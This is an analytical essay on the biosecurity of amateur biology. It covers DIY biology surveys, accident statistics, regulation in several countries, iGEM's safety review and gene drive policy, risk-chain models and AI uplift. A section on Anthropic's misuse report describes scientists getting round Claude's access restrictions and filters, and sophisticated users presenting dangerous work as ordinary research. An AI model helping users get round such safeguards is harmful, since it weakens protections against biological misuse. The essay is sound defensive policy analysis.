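Much of the reassurance about amateur biologists comes from the Wilson Center survey that Grushkin and colleagues published in 2013. At the time, journalists were speculating that a lone biohacker might start an epidemic or assassinate a president with a tailor-made virus. The survey gave policymakers their first data on what amateurs were doing.

Respondents could name more than one workplace. About 46% worked in community laboratories, 35% in hackerspaces, 28% in academic, corporate or government laboratories and 26% at home. Only 8%, or 23 people, worked exclusively at home. Grushkin and colleagues concluded that most amateurs did not work alone or anonymously. On a scale from 1 (completely private) to 5 (completely transparent), 73% of respondents rated their attitude to sharing their work at 4 or 5.

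Most respondents were still learning the basics, which is reassuring about what they were able to do. Of the 210 people who answered a question about biosafety levels, twelve had worked at Level 2 in the previous two years, mostly with human cell lines, which do not cause disease but can carry infections. One person claimed to work with pit vipers. Grushkin and colleagues could not establish what the Level 2 work involved or where it took place, so the most worrying answers are difficult to interpret.

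The survey is much weaker evidence about people who work alone. The team recruited through the DIYbio.org message board, online forums at hackerspaces and community laboratories, and the movement's leaders. People who avoid all of these were unlikely to hear about the survey. The 92% of respondents who used shared spaces therefore partly reflects where the team recruited. The estimated response rate of 8% to 12% has the same problem, because it relies on an estimate that the whole community has 3,000 to 4,000 people, which the team based on the message board's subscribers and the laboratories' own estimates.

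Grushkin designed the questions, with input from Kuiken and from Jason Bobe of DIYbio.org. He had also co-founded Genspace, so he had an interest in showing that community laboratories were safe. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a sceptic would reasonably want an independent team to repeat the work. In the published results, Grushkin and colleagues write that 150 people reported a single workplace, but the numbers they list for each type of workplace add up to only 119.

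They also advised policymakers not to project amateurs' abilities more than five to seven years ahead. By that standard, the survey's reassuring findings about ability have been out of date since 2020 at the latest.

Later data have not replaced it. *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025) draws on a 2021 survey with 152 usable responses, collected through social media, email lists and meet-up groups. Eireiner acknowledges that the survey is not fully representative; the DIYbio Google Group alone had more than 5,100 members in 2022. Counts of the community vary widely. Brookings' *Do it yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* put the American movement at nearly 30,000 people in 2017, but that figure includes "enthusiasts" and "followers", who may never have run an experiment. CSER's *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy* counts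 more than 160 active groups worldwide but does not give the number of projects they run.

### The incident record

Neither Grushkin and colleagues nor Eireiner reports an outbreak, a serious infection or an attack that began in a community laboratory. The best-known incidents happened elsewhere. In 2004, police went to the home of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, after his wife died. They noticed his laboratory equipment and called the FBI. The biology was harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained bacteria. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. In 2017, Bavarian authorities found disease-causing bacteria in home gene-editing kits from the United States that were meant to contain only a harmless strain. European health officials judged the risk to users to be low, but the case shows that documents about a microbe's origin do not guarantee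 what is in the tube. In 2026, authorities discovered an illegal laboratory in a Las Vegas house, which a survey of community laboratories would not cover.

The Wilson Center survey also found practices that could lead to accidents. About 38% of respondents worked in more than one place, and some carried parts of their experiments between sites. Eight of 212 people disposed of waste at university laboratories, perhaps without the university's knowledge. Grushkin and colleagues considered the danger small as long as the work stayed at Biosafety Level 1.

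A shortage of known accidents is some evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much. Call one project running for one year a project-year, and let *p* be the chance of a serious accident in it. If project-years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

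(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical "rule of three", 3,000 project-years without an accident can't rule out a true rate as high as one accident per 1,000 project-years, though it may be lower.

The calculation assumes that every accident becomes known. A small laboratory that depends on its landlord's goodwill has good reasons to keep quiet about one, and a person working at home may not recognise an infection as the result of an experiment. If only a share *r* of accidents becomes known, the upper bound rises to 3/(*rn*). If one accident in ten becomes known, a clean record over 3,000 project-years would be compatible with a rate of one accident per 100 project-years.

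Nobody knows *n* for amateur biology, so nobody can calculate the risk of a typical project. The total number of accidents is easier to bound because it doesn't require knowing the number of projects. If amateurs run *N* projects a year for *T* years, then *n* = *NT*, and the upper bound on the total is *N* × 3/(*NT*) = 3/*T* accidents a year. If American community laboratories have had no serious accidents in the 16 years since the first ones opened, and someone would have heard of any that occurred, the data would still be compatible with a rate as high as about one every five years. The upper bound on the current rate would be higher if the laboratories are busier now than their average over those years.

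It is also generous to assume that the projects are independent, because a hundred projects that share one safety officer and one set of equipment provide less evidence than a hundred in separate laboratories. The rule is also of little use for estimating deliberate misuse, because a person who plans to cause harm is not a randomly chosen member of the evening class. A record built mostly on simple work at the lowest biosafety level cannot show what would happen if AI helped amateurs attempt harder projects.

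None of this shows that community laboratories are more dangerous than universities. One of Eireiner's Canadian interviewees argued that community laboratories are too small to have the mistakes and illegal acts that occur at universities. A fair comparison would need accident rates for similar work in both places, and no one has collected them for community laboratories.

### Rules from outside

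The United States has relied heavily on voluntary practice and outreach. In 2010, a presidential commission on bioethics recommended no new regulations for synthetic biology and called for "prudent vigilance". According to a summary of early official reports on the iGEM (2014) website, both the commission and a United Nations report considered amateurs too unsophisticated to create a human pathogen, even by accident, but one report warned that a growing risk in the medium to long term "cannot be denied". The Harvard geneticist George Church proposed licences for amateur synthetic biologists.

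FBI agents met leading DIY biologists at conferences in 2011 and 2012, where each side explained its work and concerns. According to Grushkin and colleagues, most American community laboratory directors then had a contact at the Bureau. Members can call these contacts about suspicious behaviour, and an agent who has visited a community laboratory may be less likely to mistake an amateur for a terrorist, as happened with Steve Kurtz. Both benefits depend on people being willing to talk to the FBI.

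Canada has also favoured outreach. Its Public Health Agency hosted national summits for DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. Regulators treat DIY biologists' work as safe until proven otherwise, although community laboratories must meet the same requirements as academic and industrial ones. Eireiner's Canadian interviewees praised the agency, partly because it had added no new rules.

Britain requires more paperwork in advance. The University of Cambridge's *Legislation Summary, University Requirements and Guidance* explains that anyone responsible for premises used for genetic modification must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and pay a fee before work starts. Some higher-risk activities need a separate notification. The rules apply to both community laboratories and universities, but a university has a safety office to fill in the forms. Eireiner found that, in practice, the HSE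 largely leaves amateurs alone. Most of her British interviewees had never heard from a regulator, and the agency relied on academics and other outside sources for information about amateurs.

Germany is stricter. Under its Genetic Engineering Act of 1990, even the lowest-risk genetic modification must take place in a laboratory registered with the state authorities, and riskier work needs further approval. Most German community laboratories avoid genetic modification altogether. Many of Eireiner's interviewees there supported the restrictions and said they had plenty to do without engineering bacteria. They complained mainly about the cost of equipping a compliant laboratory and the difficulty of finding out which official to ask.

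### Did regulation shrink Britain's laboratories?

British community biology peaked around 2016 and 2017 and then declined. By 2022, only the community laboratories in London and Cambridge had notified the Health and Safety Executive that they carried out genetic modification. Some observers blame the rules, particularly the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014.

The timing does not fit very well, because activity kept growing for two or three years after the 2014 regulations, and Britain had already required laboratories to notify the authorities of their premises under regulations from 2000. The 2014 regulations could have had a delayed effect if new groups managed the initial paperwork but wore themselves out keeping up with it. Showing this would require knowing which laboratories closed, when they closed, and whether they had been doing genetic modification.

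Eireiner's interviews provide some support for the claim. One British organiser described the barriers to genetic modification as "very, very, very high", because people cannot begin at home as some Americans do. But the same organiser said that no policy had been a barrier to their own laboratory, and praised the HSE's guidance. The rules may be manageable for an established laboratory but deter people from starting one, in which case regulation could reduce the number of new groups without closing any existing ones.

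None of the organisers could name a definite cause of the decline, but they suggested high rents, a shortage of suitable buildings, a lack of funding and DIY biology going out of fashion. Laboratories also lost fees and volunteer hours when members left during the pandemic. MadLab in Manchester gave up biology because other opportunities came along. Eireiner interviewed only seven British DIY biologists and recruited partly at events and active laboratories, so she could easily have missed people who had abandoned a project because of the paperwork.

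Experience in other countries makes it even less likely that strict rules alone explain the British decline. Germany has stricter rules, yet its community kept growing, partly by choosing projects that need no genetic modification. Canada is more permissive, but Montreal's group closed and Toronto's seems to have gone dormant. British rules probably made some laboratories more expensive to start and run, but the evidence doesn't show that they caused the decline, and the organisers give more weight to money and the pandemic.

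### Legitimate laboratories and people who work alone

Sundaram (2021), in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories*, argues that debates about regulation tend to ignore the self-regulation and oversight these laboratories already have. This is partly because people use "DIY-bio" for everything from citizen science to self-modification and transhumanism, so a community laboratory with an inventory and a safety officer can be grouped with someone who tests an implant on himself. Sundaram asks whether something unregulated must be unsafe, and whether oversight necessarily makes practice safer.

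These questions are a reason to treat community laboratories as a legitimate part of science and judge them by what they do. The rules at BUGSS and BioCurious resemble ordinary laboratory practice, and a regulator could check how well members follow them. Recognized laboratories could also receive grants for training and equipment, and could perhaps vouch for members who want fuller access to AI. If regulators treat all amateurs as suspects, some may leave supervised laboratories and work in secret, a danger that Grushkin and colleagues also mention.

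Community laboratories' norms do not bind people who never join. In 2011, American and European groups drafted codes of ethics that called for safe practices and peaceful purposes, but nobody has to sign them. Not everyone in the movement shares their caution. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes Meredith Patterson's 2010 *Biopunk Manifesto*, in which she accepts responsibility for research but rejects the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against uncertain risks before they have proof of harm. A biopunk might well be careful, but would decide for themselves which precautions to take.

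Laws also have trouble reaching people who work alone. The law firm Bristows notes that Britain's powers over genetically modified organisms depend on users notifying the authorities, and asks who would find out about tomatoes engineered in a potting shed. Penalties can include six months in prison and an unlimited fine, but they will not deter someone who does not expect to be caught. Controls on suppliers work better because they don't rely on the buyer's honesty. Some of Eireiner's British interviewees said they could not normally order certain materials to a home address and got them through their community laboratory.

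People who work alone have also had a reason to join a laboratory, because they need help. One Canadian told Eireiner that amateurs have to be part of the community to succeed, and that this makes further gatekeeping unnecessary. AI could weaken this informal safeguard, because a beginner who can get an experiment working with a chatbot's advice needs a community laboratory less and may never meet the people who would have noticed a dangerous mistake.

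## How the iGEM competition reviews student projects

Students who enter the iGEM competition have to show their plans to people who might notice a dangerous mistake, while an amateur working alone at home does not. Teams spend most of a year building a biological system, usually from standard genetic parts, and present it at a final event, the Grand Jamboree. They have supervisors and institutions, so they are not typical amateurs. But many are beginners, and iGEM publishes its rules, so the competition is a rare chance to see how reviewers can handle hundreds of ambitious projects by inexperienced people.

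iGEM began in 2004 with 5 teams. Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*, counts 353 teams in 2019, 249 in 2020 (the first year of the pandemic) and 397 in 2023, when more than 8,000 people took part. iGEM (2024) reported over 400 teams from more than 50 countries and regions that year, and the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026) gives more than 400 for 2025. The 2026 Jamboree, held in Paris in November, had over 430, according to Imtiaz (2026), in *QGEM wins gold medal in Paris for second year in a row*. The University of Toronto's *U of T iGEM Team Earns Top Honours* (2025) mentions only 5,000 participants for 2025, but that figure is for the Jamboree itself and includes researchers and people from industry, so it does not show that the competition has shrunk.

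iGEM has its own safety rules partly because the students' work can be newer than the law. Millett (2018), in *Governing emerging biotechnology*, writes that teams choose technologies "often in advance of national or international oversight arrangements". Piers Millett is iGEM's vice president for safety and security. *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs*, a paper on the 2013 competition, describes how iGEM built its screening programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the paper, stronger safety policies ultimately "expand, not contract, the universe of acceptable projects".

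### What teams declare

Each team first assesses its own risks on a Safety and Security Form, where the students describe their project, the hazards they see in it and how they plan to manage them. They fill in the form twice, and an instructor or the team's main contact must sign it. Anyone can read the completed forms, but since August 2021 only the team, iGEM staff and the safety committee can see names and email addresses, according to iGEM's *Final Safety Form* (2021).

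iGEM keeps a White List of low-risk organisms, genetic parts and activities that any team may use without special permission. To use anything else, a team sends the committee a Check-In Form. Work with vertebrates and some invertebrates has a separate form. Teams also need permission to use human samples, or to let their product touch any person, including themselves. No team may release its product outside the laboratory.

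The White List lets experts spend their time on the few projects that need their attention. The community laboratory BUGSS uses a similar system. Under both systems, beginners may not notice when a plan needs permission.

iGEM has tightened these rules over time. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2018) required teams to complete a Check-In Form before they used anything off the White List. Under iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2019), the committee had to have approved the form first. For 2025, iGEM created a separate competition for high schools and confined their teams to the White List altogether. *Designing Safety Policies* may be right that good rules can make more projects acceptable, but this one plainly made fewer acceptable for school students.

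### Who checks the forms

Two companies do much of the routine checking, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an account of four cases from the competition. One uses software to look for hazardous genetic parts, and the other employs certified biosafety professionals who read every project and look for risks the students have missed. Formal reviews take place when most teams are about to start laboratory work and again when most have finished. Judges see the projects later and can write to iGEM's safety staff if they suspect a team has broken a rule.

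Serious concerns go to the Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteers include specialists and current and former regulators from several countries. The committee can ask for a fuller risk assessment, suggest changes, refuse permission or discipline a team. Staff from the Public Health Agency of Canada sit on it, so a student with a difficult question may get an answer from someone who works for a regulator.

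In 2018, for example, a European team asked to use a genetic part from a disease-causing bacterium in a harmless one. iGEM's committee noticed that the team's form named a different source for the part than its first request had, and asked the students to explain. It then went through their plans and safety measures with them while they consulted their university's biosafety committee. iGEM's committee and the university both approved the work.

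The question of export law was harder to settle. The Canadian members of the committee consulted colleagues in government and concluded that it was unclear whether export controls applied. The team could have sought a formal ruling, but nobody could promise one before the competition ended. iGEM later took the case to the group of countries that coordinates these controls. A student team would have struggled to get this far alone, and even with expert help this one did not get a clear legal answer in time.

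The Check-In Form also combines help with scrutiny. iGEM's *Check In* (2017) presents the form as a quick way to have experts approve a plan or suggest changes, and encourages students to fill it in themselves rather than leave it to their instructor. Beginners have more reason to be frank with a reviewer who might improve their project than with one who can only reject it.

### Medals and disqualification

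iGEM awards a medal to every team that meets the criteria, so teams do not compete with each other for medals. Under iGEM's *Judging Handbook* (2025), students must explain why they think their project is "responsible and good for the world" to earn a silver medal. For gold, they must also impress the judges in three special-prize areas of their choice, which can include safety and security. Under the handbook, students should also consider how others could misuse their work, however unlikely that seems.

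A team that leaves out required safety information or misses a deadline risks immediate disqualification, according to iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021). iGEM can also report the team to its institution. Under iGEM's *Rules of Conduct* (2021), ignorance of the rules is not an excuse.

The planning guide of one 2026 team, UH iGEM (2026), shows how students see these incentives. It puts the safety forms on a list of items to print and pin up, because the team could lose its medal by missing any of them. But it marks the safety page of the team's website only as "recommended", and it tells members that documentation and presentation separate winners from everyone else. Medals probably get teams to fill in the forms, but it is less clear that they make students think harder about risk. A team worried about its medal might make its project sound as safe as possible. iGEM tries to counter this by treating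 failure to declare some kinds of work as an offence in itself.

### How many projects raise concerns?

iGEM reviews all its projects, so the number it screens each year is roughly the number of teams. There is much less information about what the reviewers find. Neither *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* nor Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, give a yearly total of projects that reviewers flagged, changed or rejected.

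Millett and colleagues give counts for one technology, gene drives, which teams need special permission to work on. Three teams in 2017 and three in 2018 declared that they were working on gene drives, but the committee found that none of them was. If the competition was about as large in those years as in 2019, around one team in a hundred made such a mistaken declaration each year. Resolving these cases presumably took the teams little more than some correspondence.

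In the best-described case of a project changed because of possible misuse, the students identified the risk themselves. In 2018 a team from Bielefeld, in Germany, planned to engineer bacteria that would help recycle electronic waste. They realised someone could use the same idea to damage working devices, and switched to recovering metal from mine water. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* acknowledges that the bacteria would have made a poor weapon. Still, a reviewer looking for dangerous microbes could easily have missed the problem. The students found it because earlier teams at their university had worked on dual-use questions.

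The Bielefeld students also surveyed other iGEM participants and received 249 responses from 39 countries. Of the respondents, 61% did not know the definition of "dual use" and 60% did not know whom to ask about a concern, even though iGEM puts unusual effort into safety. The respondents may not be typical, and someone can act responsibly without knowing the term. But a student who does not know whom to ask about a concern is unlikely to report it.

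### The gene drive project

A gene drive is a genetic change that an organism passes on to more of its offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so the change can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against invasive species and disease-carrying insects. The effects of an accidental release could reach several countries and last for generations.

iGEM's safety committee discussed gene drives in September 2015 and thought it had several years to write a policy. But just 11 months after researchers published a key demonstration, an undergraduate team from the University of Minnesota had a project under way. The students worked in yeast and got some of the components to function, but not a complete gene drive. They had thought about the environmental and ethical questions, and they proposed a second system to reverse the first.

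iGEM found out only when the team arrived to present its work in October 2016. The students had filled in the general safety form, and a certified professional had reviewed it without raising a concern. Nothing in the project matched what reviewers were looking for, such as pathogens or invasive species. The university's biosafety office had no requirement to report gene drives, and nobody had told it about this one. Leading researchers in the field did not think the project was dangerous, according to a press report that Millett and colleagues cite, but iGEM still counts it as a near miss.

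The committee spent a lot of time with the students, who had not expected so much scrutiny. It began drafting a policy at the same Jamboree, and could work quickly because it had already discussed the issues and knew the leading researchers. iGEM published the policy in February 2017.

The policy bans gene drives unless the committee grants an exception, an approach Millett and colleagues call "no, but". To get one, a team must show that its plan is safe and follows published safeguards. The students and their faculty adviser must also join a call with a researcher who has worked on gene drives and a current or former regulator. These experts review the plan and help improve it before the committee decides. A team that keeps a gene drive project secret can be disqualified. Because some teams don't know the rules, reviewers also look for undeclared work in project descriptions and on team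 websites.

iGEM defined a gene drive mainly by what it does, so that the policy would not become outdated with each new technique. The definition confused people, as the six mistaken declarations show. The committee agreed a clearer version, with explicit exclusions, in November 2018. It put this on the 2018 website straight away because students were already planning their next projects, and it updated the full policy in May 2019. Even then, Millett and colleagues noticed while writing their paper that readers could take the definition's examples for a complete list, and they had the wording changed.

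This cycle of trying a rule, seeing how people misread it and revising it is an example of what iGEM calls adaptive risk management. The committee holds a workshop every year to look for new technologies and problems. Adaptive rules suit a fast-moving field, but because they change, a team cannot rely on what last year's students were allowed to do.

Millett and colleagues draw six lessons, which they address mainly to policymakers in the United States:

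1. Gene drives deserve special attention, because they could have very wide effects and nobody is sure how to assess risks that cross borders and generations.
2. Regulators should manage the risks adaptively, because the technology changes faster than formal rules.
3. Reviews by individual experts need other methods alongside them. There are too few experts, they can be wrong, and they may lack other relevant kinds of expertise.
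4. Existing biosafety and biosecurity reviews may miss gene drives in practice, even if the rules cover them on paper.
5. Risk management should include discussion of values and of the wider effects of the research.
6. Governments need a regular way to spot new technologies that their rules will not handle well.

The 2016 project strongly supports the warning about existing reviews. The reviewer was qualified and the students were open about their work, but the process failed because nobody had told the reviewer to look for this kind of hazard. The support for looking ahead is somewhat mixed, because iGEM had spotted gene drives a year early and still had no policy in time, although its preparation helped it write one quickly afterwards.

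No team has declared a gene drive project since the 2019 revision, and Millett and colleagues report no gene drive research in the competition after 2016. They suggest that the extra work and early warnings may have deterred students. That is good for safety, but the policy does not seem to have expanded the range of projects that students attempt in this case, and the approval process has not yet been tested on a safe gene drive project. It is also unclear whether reviewers would catch a team that did not declare its gene drive work, because there has been no confirmed gene drive project for them to find.

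### How much of this is evidence?

Most accounts of iGEM's safety programme come from people who run it or advise it. Millett and Tessa Alexanian both worked for iGEM when they published the gene drive paper. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity* refers to the programme as "we" and "us". *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* calls the reviews "rigorous", but cites an earlier paper by Millett and colleagues for its description of them. Millett and Todd Kuiken, another author of the gene drive paper, also co-wrote the 2013 survey that did much to reassure policymakers about amateur biologists. So the literatures on iGEM and community laboratories are less independent than they look.

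Insiders have been fairly candid about the problems with iGEM's review. They published an account of the 2016 near miss, including why their own review failed, and they acknowledge that some teams ignore the rules or don't know them. An organisation that only wanted good publicity would have left this out. However, their account of one failure doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

There is also no comparison group. iGEM students have a faculty supervisor and usually a university biosafety office, and they risk losing a medal. If they work safely, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the effect of iGEM's review, researchers would need similar teams that did not go through it, but iGEM could hardly exempt some teams from safety checks for an experiment.

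A more practical test would be to give reviewers invented project forms, some with hazards that a panel of experts had agreed on in advance, and count how many hazards they catch and how many harmless projects they flag. This would measure how accurate the reviewers are, but not whether they change how students behave. Experts might also disagree about the right answers. iGEM (2021) acknowledged that there is no international consensus on how best to identify and assess these risks, and it invited that year's teams to join a study of why people see them so differently.

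iGEM also struggles to find enough reviewers for the few hundred projects it receives each year. David Gillum, writing as president-elect of the biosafety association ABSA International, says that reviewing the teams' forms is becoming more complex and that competitions like iGEM need more professionals to take part.

### Does iGEM have rules on AI?

iGEM has welcomed AI as a subject. Teams can enter in a "Software and AI" category, and the planning guide from UH iGEM still lists it for 2026. But the 2025 judging handbook contains no rule on the use of AI in its sections on safety, conduct, attribution and medals. The attribution form has a table for each team member's work and another for outside people, groups and institutions, with no separate place for an AI system. A rule could exist elsewhere in iGEM's documents, but a judge who relied on these sections would not know about it.

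Other competitions have gone further. The *International Rules for Pre-Collegiate Research*, which govern school science fairs, let students use AI as a resource in 2026–27 if they cite it, but bar them from using generative AI to write their research plan, abstract or poster. These changes are about honesty and independent work, and would do little to stop a student from following dangerous advice.

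iGEM's safety rules still apply to work that involves AI. A team that wants to use an organism off the White List needs permission whether the idea came from a professor or a chatbot. AI could nevertheless make the reviewers' work harder. A polished risk assessment used to be some evidence that the students understood their project, and now a chatbot can write one for them. AI may also help teams attempt newer and less familiar designs, which are the kind that the reviewer missed in 2016. A question on the form about how the team used AI, followed by a short conversation with the students, would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

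### What could carry over to AI assistance

The most useful idea for AI companies is to review projects instead of individual questions. A filter cannot distinguish a teacher from an attacker using only a request about viral proteins. An iGEM reviewer knows what the team wants to make, where it will work and who supervises it. An AI company could collect similar information when, for example, a student team applies for fuller access. This information would be less useful if nobody checked it. iGEM can check it because a supervisor signs for the team, the team has a public website, and the students eventually appear before a judge.

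AI companies could also help users while scrutinizing their projects. When a filter blocks a harmless question or sends it to a weaker model, the user learns little about how to make the project acceptable. The gene drive policy is much stricter than most filters, but under it students can learn how to apply for an exception and talk to experts. A similar process could work for a small number of serious amateur projects. If companies also published a list of topics that are always allowed, most other users wouldn't need to ask.

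Revising rules yearly would be too slow for AI companies. The Minnesota project surprised iGEM within 11 months, and the companies release new models more often than that. They could still follow iGEM in revising rules at fixed times and publishing the reasons, including which harmless requests the old rules caught by mistake.

The main obstacle to reviewing AI users' projects this way is scale. With 430 teams and two forms each, iGEM has about 860 main safety forms to review in a year. If a million AI users each had one biology project, and a professional spent an hour on each project twice a year, the work would take two million hours, or about 1,000 full-time reviewers. Many users would also expect an answer to a single question within seconds, before a committee could meet. Millett and colleagues suggest that machine learning might help decide which cases need an expert. That would save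 much time, but an automated reviewer could repeat the 2016 mistake if it looked only for familiar hazards.

iGEM's penalties would carry over even less well. They work on students who have spent months on a project, want a medal and have given their names to a university. An anonymous chatbot user has none of these things to lose, and a person who plans to hurt someone would not describe the plan honestly on a form. iGEM's methods are therefore best suited to helping honest people avoid mistakes and get permission for unusual work. They offer much less protection against someone who lies.

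## Who is most likely to misuse biology

Restricting what amateurs can learn from AI prevents harm only if some of them, or people posing as them, would otherwise have caused it. The historical record gives limited help in judging this, because very few people have used biology as a weapon. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes a "near total absence" of biological attacks by armies or terrorists, but adds that experts have become less sure of what they know about state programmes. Swiss life scientists who discussed the subject for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed to only one large case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001.

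The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, attempted biological attacks and failed. Both cases suggest that trained people have been more dangerous than amateurs. But these are only two cases, and both happened before untrained people could ask an AI for help.

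### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) offers a simple way to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and hostile governments. A person or group that wants to cause harm has to pass *N* stages in a row, and failure at any stage ends the attempt. Their chance of passing a stage depends on their power, which roughly means the resources they can bring to it.

The model has two main assumptions. Weak actors are very common and powerful ones very rare (a power law), and the chance of passing a stage follows an S-shaped curve, so it is tiny for the weak, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the powerful. If *f*(*x*) is the share of harmful actors with power *x*, and *s*(*x*) is their chance of passing one stage, then the number who succeed is proportional to

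*f*(*x*) × *s*(*x*)^*N*

Having more stages hurts weak actors most, because they have to get lucky at each of the *N* stages. Suppose that 10,000 weak actors and 10 powerful ones intend harm, and that a weak actor has a 10% chance of passing each stage while a powerful one has a 90% chance. These numbers are invented and far too high for the real world, but they show how the result depends on the number of stages.

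| Stages | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

With five stages, almost every success comes from the powerful group, even though it is a thousand times smaller. With two stages, the weak group accounts for more than nine in ten successes. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general result. They find that a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an attack happened, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of stages falls. This result does not show how likely an attack is.

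If AI raised a weak actor's chance of success from 10% to 50% at one of the five stages, the weak group's expected successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, still far below 5.9. If AI did this at all five stages, the group's expected successes would rise to about 312. A chatbot that helps with only one part of a project therefore adds much less risk than one that helps throughout.

Sandberg and Nelson find that if the stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits people most. For example, a weak actor might have a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 1 in 100,000 chance at the fifth. An AI that made success certain at the four easy stages would raise the actor's overall chance by only about 50%, while one that made success at the fifth stage ten times as likely would raise it tenfold.

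The model treats the stages as independent for people of equal power, an assumption that is easy to misapply to a group whose members differ in power. A 10% average success rate at every stage could mean that everyone has a 10% chance each time, or that a tenth of the group can complete every stage and the rest can complete none. In the second case, 1,000 of the 10,000 weak actors succeed, however many stages there are. Amateur biologists range from complete beginners to people with doctorates, so an average for the whole group could badly understate what the most capable can do.

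### Is one stage much harder than the rest?

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one late stage is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, and that AI and better biotechnology do little to make it easier. If so, only a well-resourced group that set out to do harm could cause a global catastrophe. Montague concludes that governments should look for the large footprint such a programme would leave, and put less weight on "damaging" controls over what large numbers of people can access.

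If this is right, restrictions on amateurs do almost nothing about the worst risks. But Montague offers the difficulty of that stage as a theoretical argument, made in the absence of data, and a great deal depends on it. The argument also covers only harm on a global scale. The anthrax letters killed five people and caused widespread alarm without coming anywhere near that. Smaller attacks may involve fewer or easier stages, which is where Sandberg and Nelson's model gives weak actors a larger share of the risk. (Montague describes them as having concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger as a class, but in their abstract they say this only of short chains.)

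### How much could the number of beginners matter?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified a similar chain for one threat, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. He considered about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. He estimated the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. In a scenario where AI makes another 10% of the STEM graduates technically capable and also helps with planning, the chance rises to about 1% a year unless companies or governments take further precautions.

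The size of the groups explains much of the increase. Ten per cent of the 20 million graduates is 2 million people, more than 13 times the number of laboratory biologists with doctorates. An AI that made all those biologists capable would add fewer people than one that modestly raised the share of graduates who are capable.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% a year for the current risk and 0.15% to 13% for the AI scenario, so the low end of the AI range equals his central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their rough agreement with Righetti is mildly reassuring, but they were using a model he had already built, and there is no record of such epidemics to check it against.

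### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence about real users is scarce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five biology cases among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous, one how a family of viruses disables the immune system, and two toxins. All five involved working scientists who had got round the rules that bar Claude's use in some countries.

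Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists meant harm. It writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and withholds their names and institutions partly to protect them. The headline of Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, sounds more alarming, but the story reports that the company could not establish whether the research was legitimate.

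Claude's help varied a great deal. The filters limited one researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. Another user had a stronger model draft a complete grant application in about an hour. In the two toxin cases, the filter let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds that might become medicines.

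Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and only some as having notable dual-use potential. The company concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat, but do show that scientists linked to worrying state programmes want to use its models and regularly get round its restrictions.

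### What the cases reveal about amateurs

Anthropic's five cases provide very little evidence about misuse by amateurs, because the search covered only activity connected with state institutions. It would have found no amateurs even if thousands of them were misusing Claude. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical misuse. A beginner's clumsy request that was blocked at once is unlikely to have been included.

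Anthropic's investigators do report on people working alone when they find them. In the same publication, they describe individual hackers who used Claude to run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The lack of a similar biology case is therefore slightly reassuring. But a beginner with bad intentions may be harder to detect than a hacker, because the only evidence might be a few odd questions rather than victims and stolen data. Such a person could also use another company's model, or an open-weight one that no company monitors.

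The cases suggest that intent is harder to judge in trained people. According to Anthropic, openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because sophisticated ones can present the same work as ordinary research. A filter that looks for stated intentions may therefore catch more careless beginners than careful professionals, and Anthropic doesn't know how many of those professionals it has missed.

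### Do experts or beginners matter more?

Trained people are closer to being able to do something dangerous and better at judging an AI's answers, so they may need only a little help. Some biosecurity writers argue that companies should first measure how much their AI helps experts, because by the time beginners succeed, people with partial training may have had useful help for months or years. Jefferson and colleagues made a related point about skill in 2014, using a comparison from a workshop they had held. Engineers build planes from well-understood parts, but that doesn't mean just anyone can build one and fly it.

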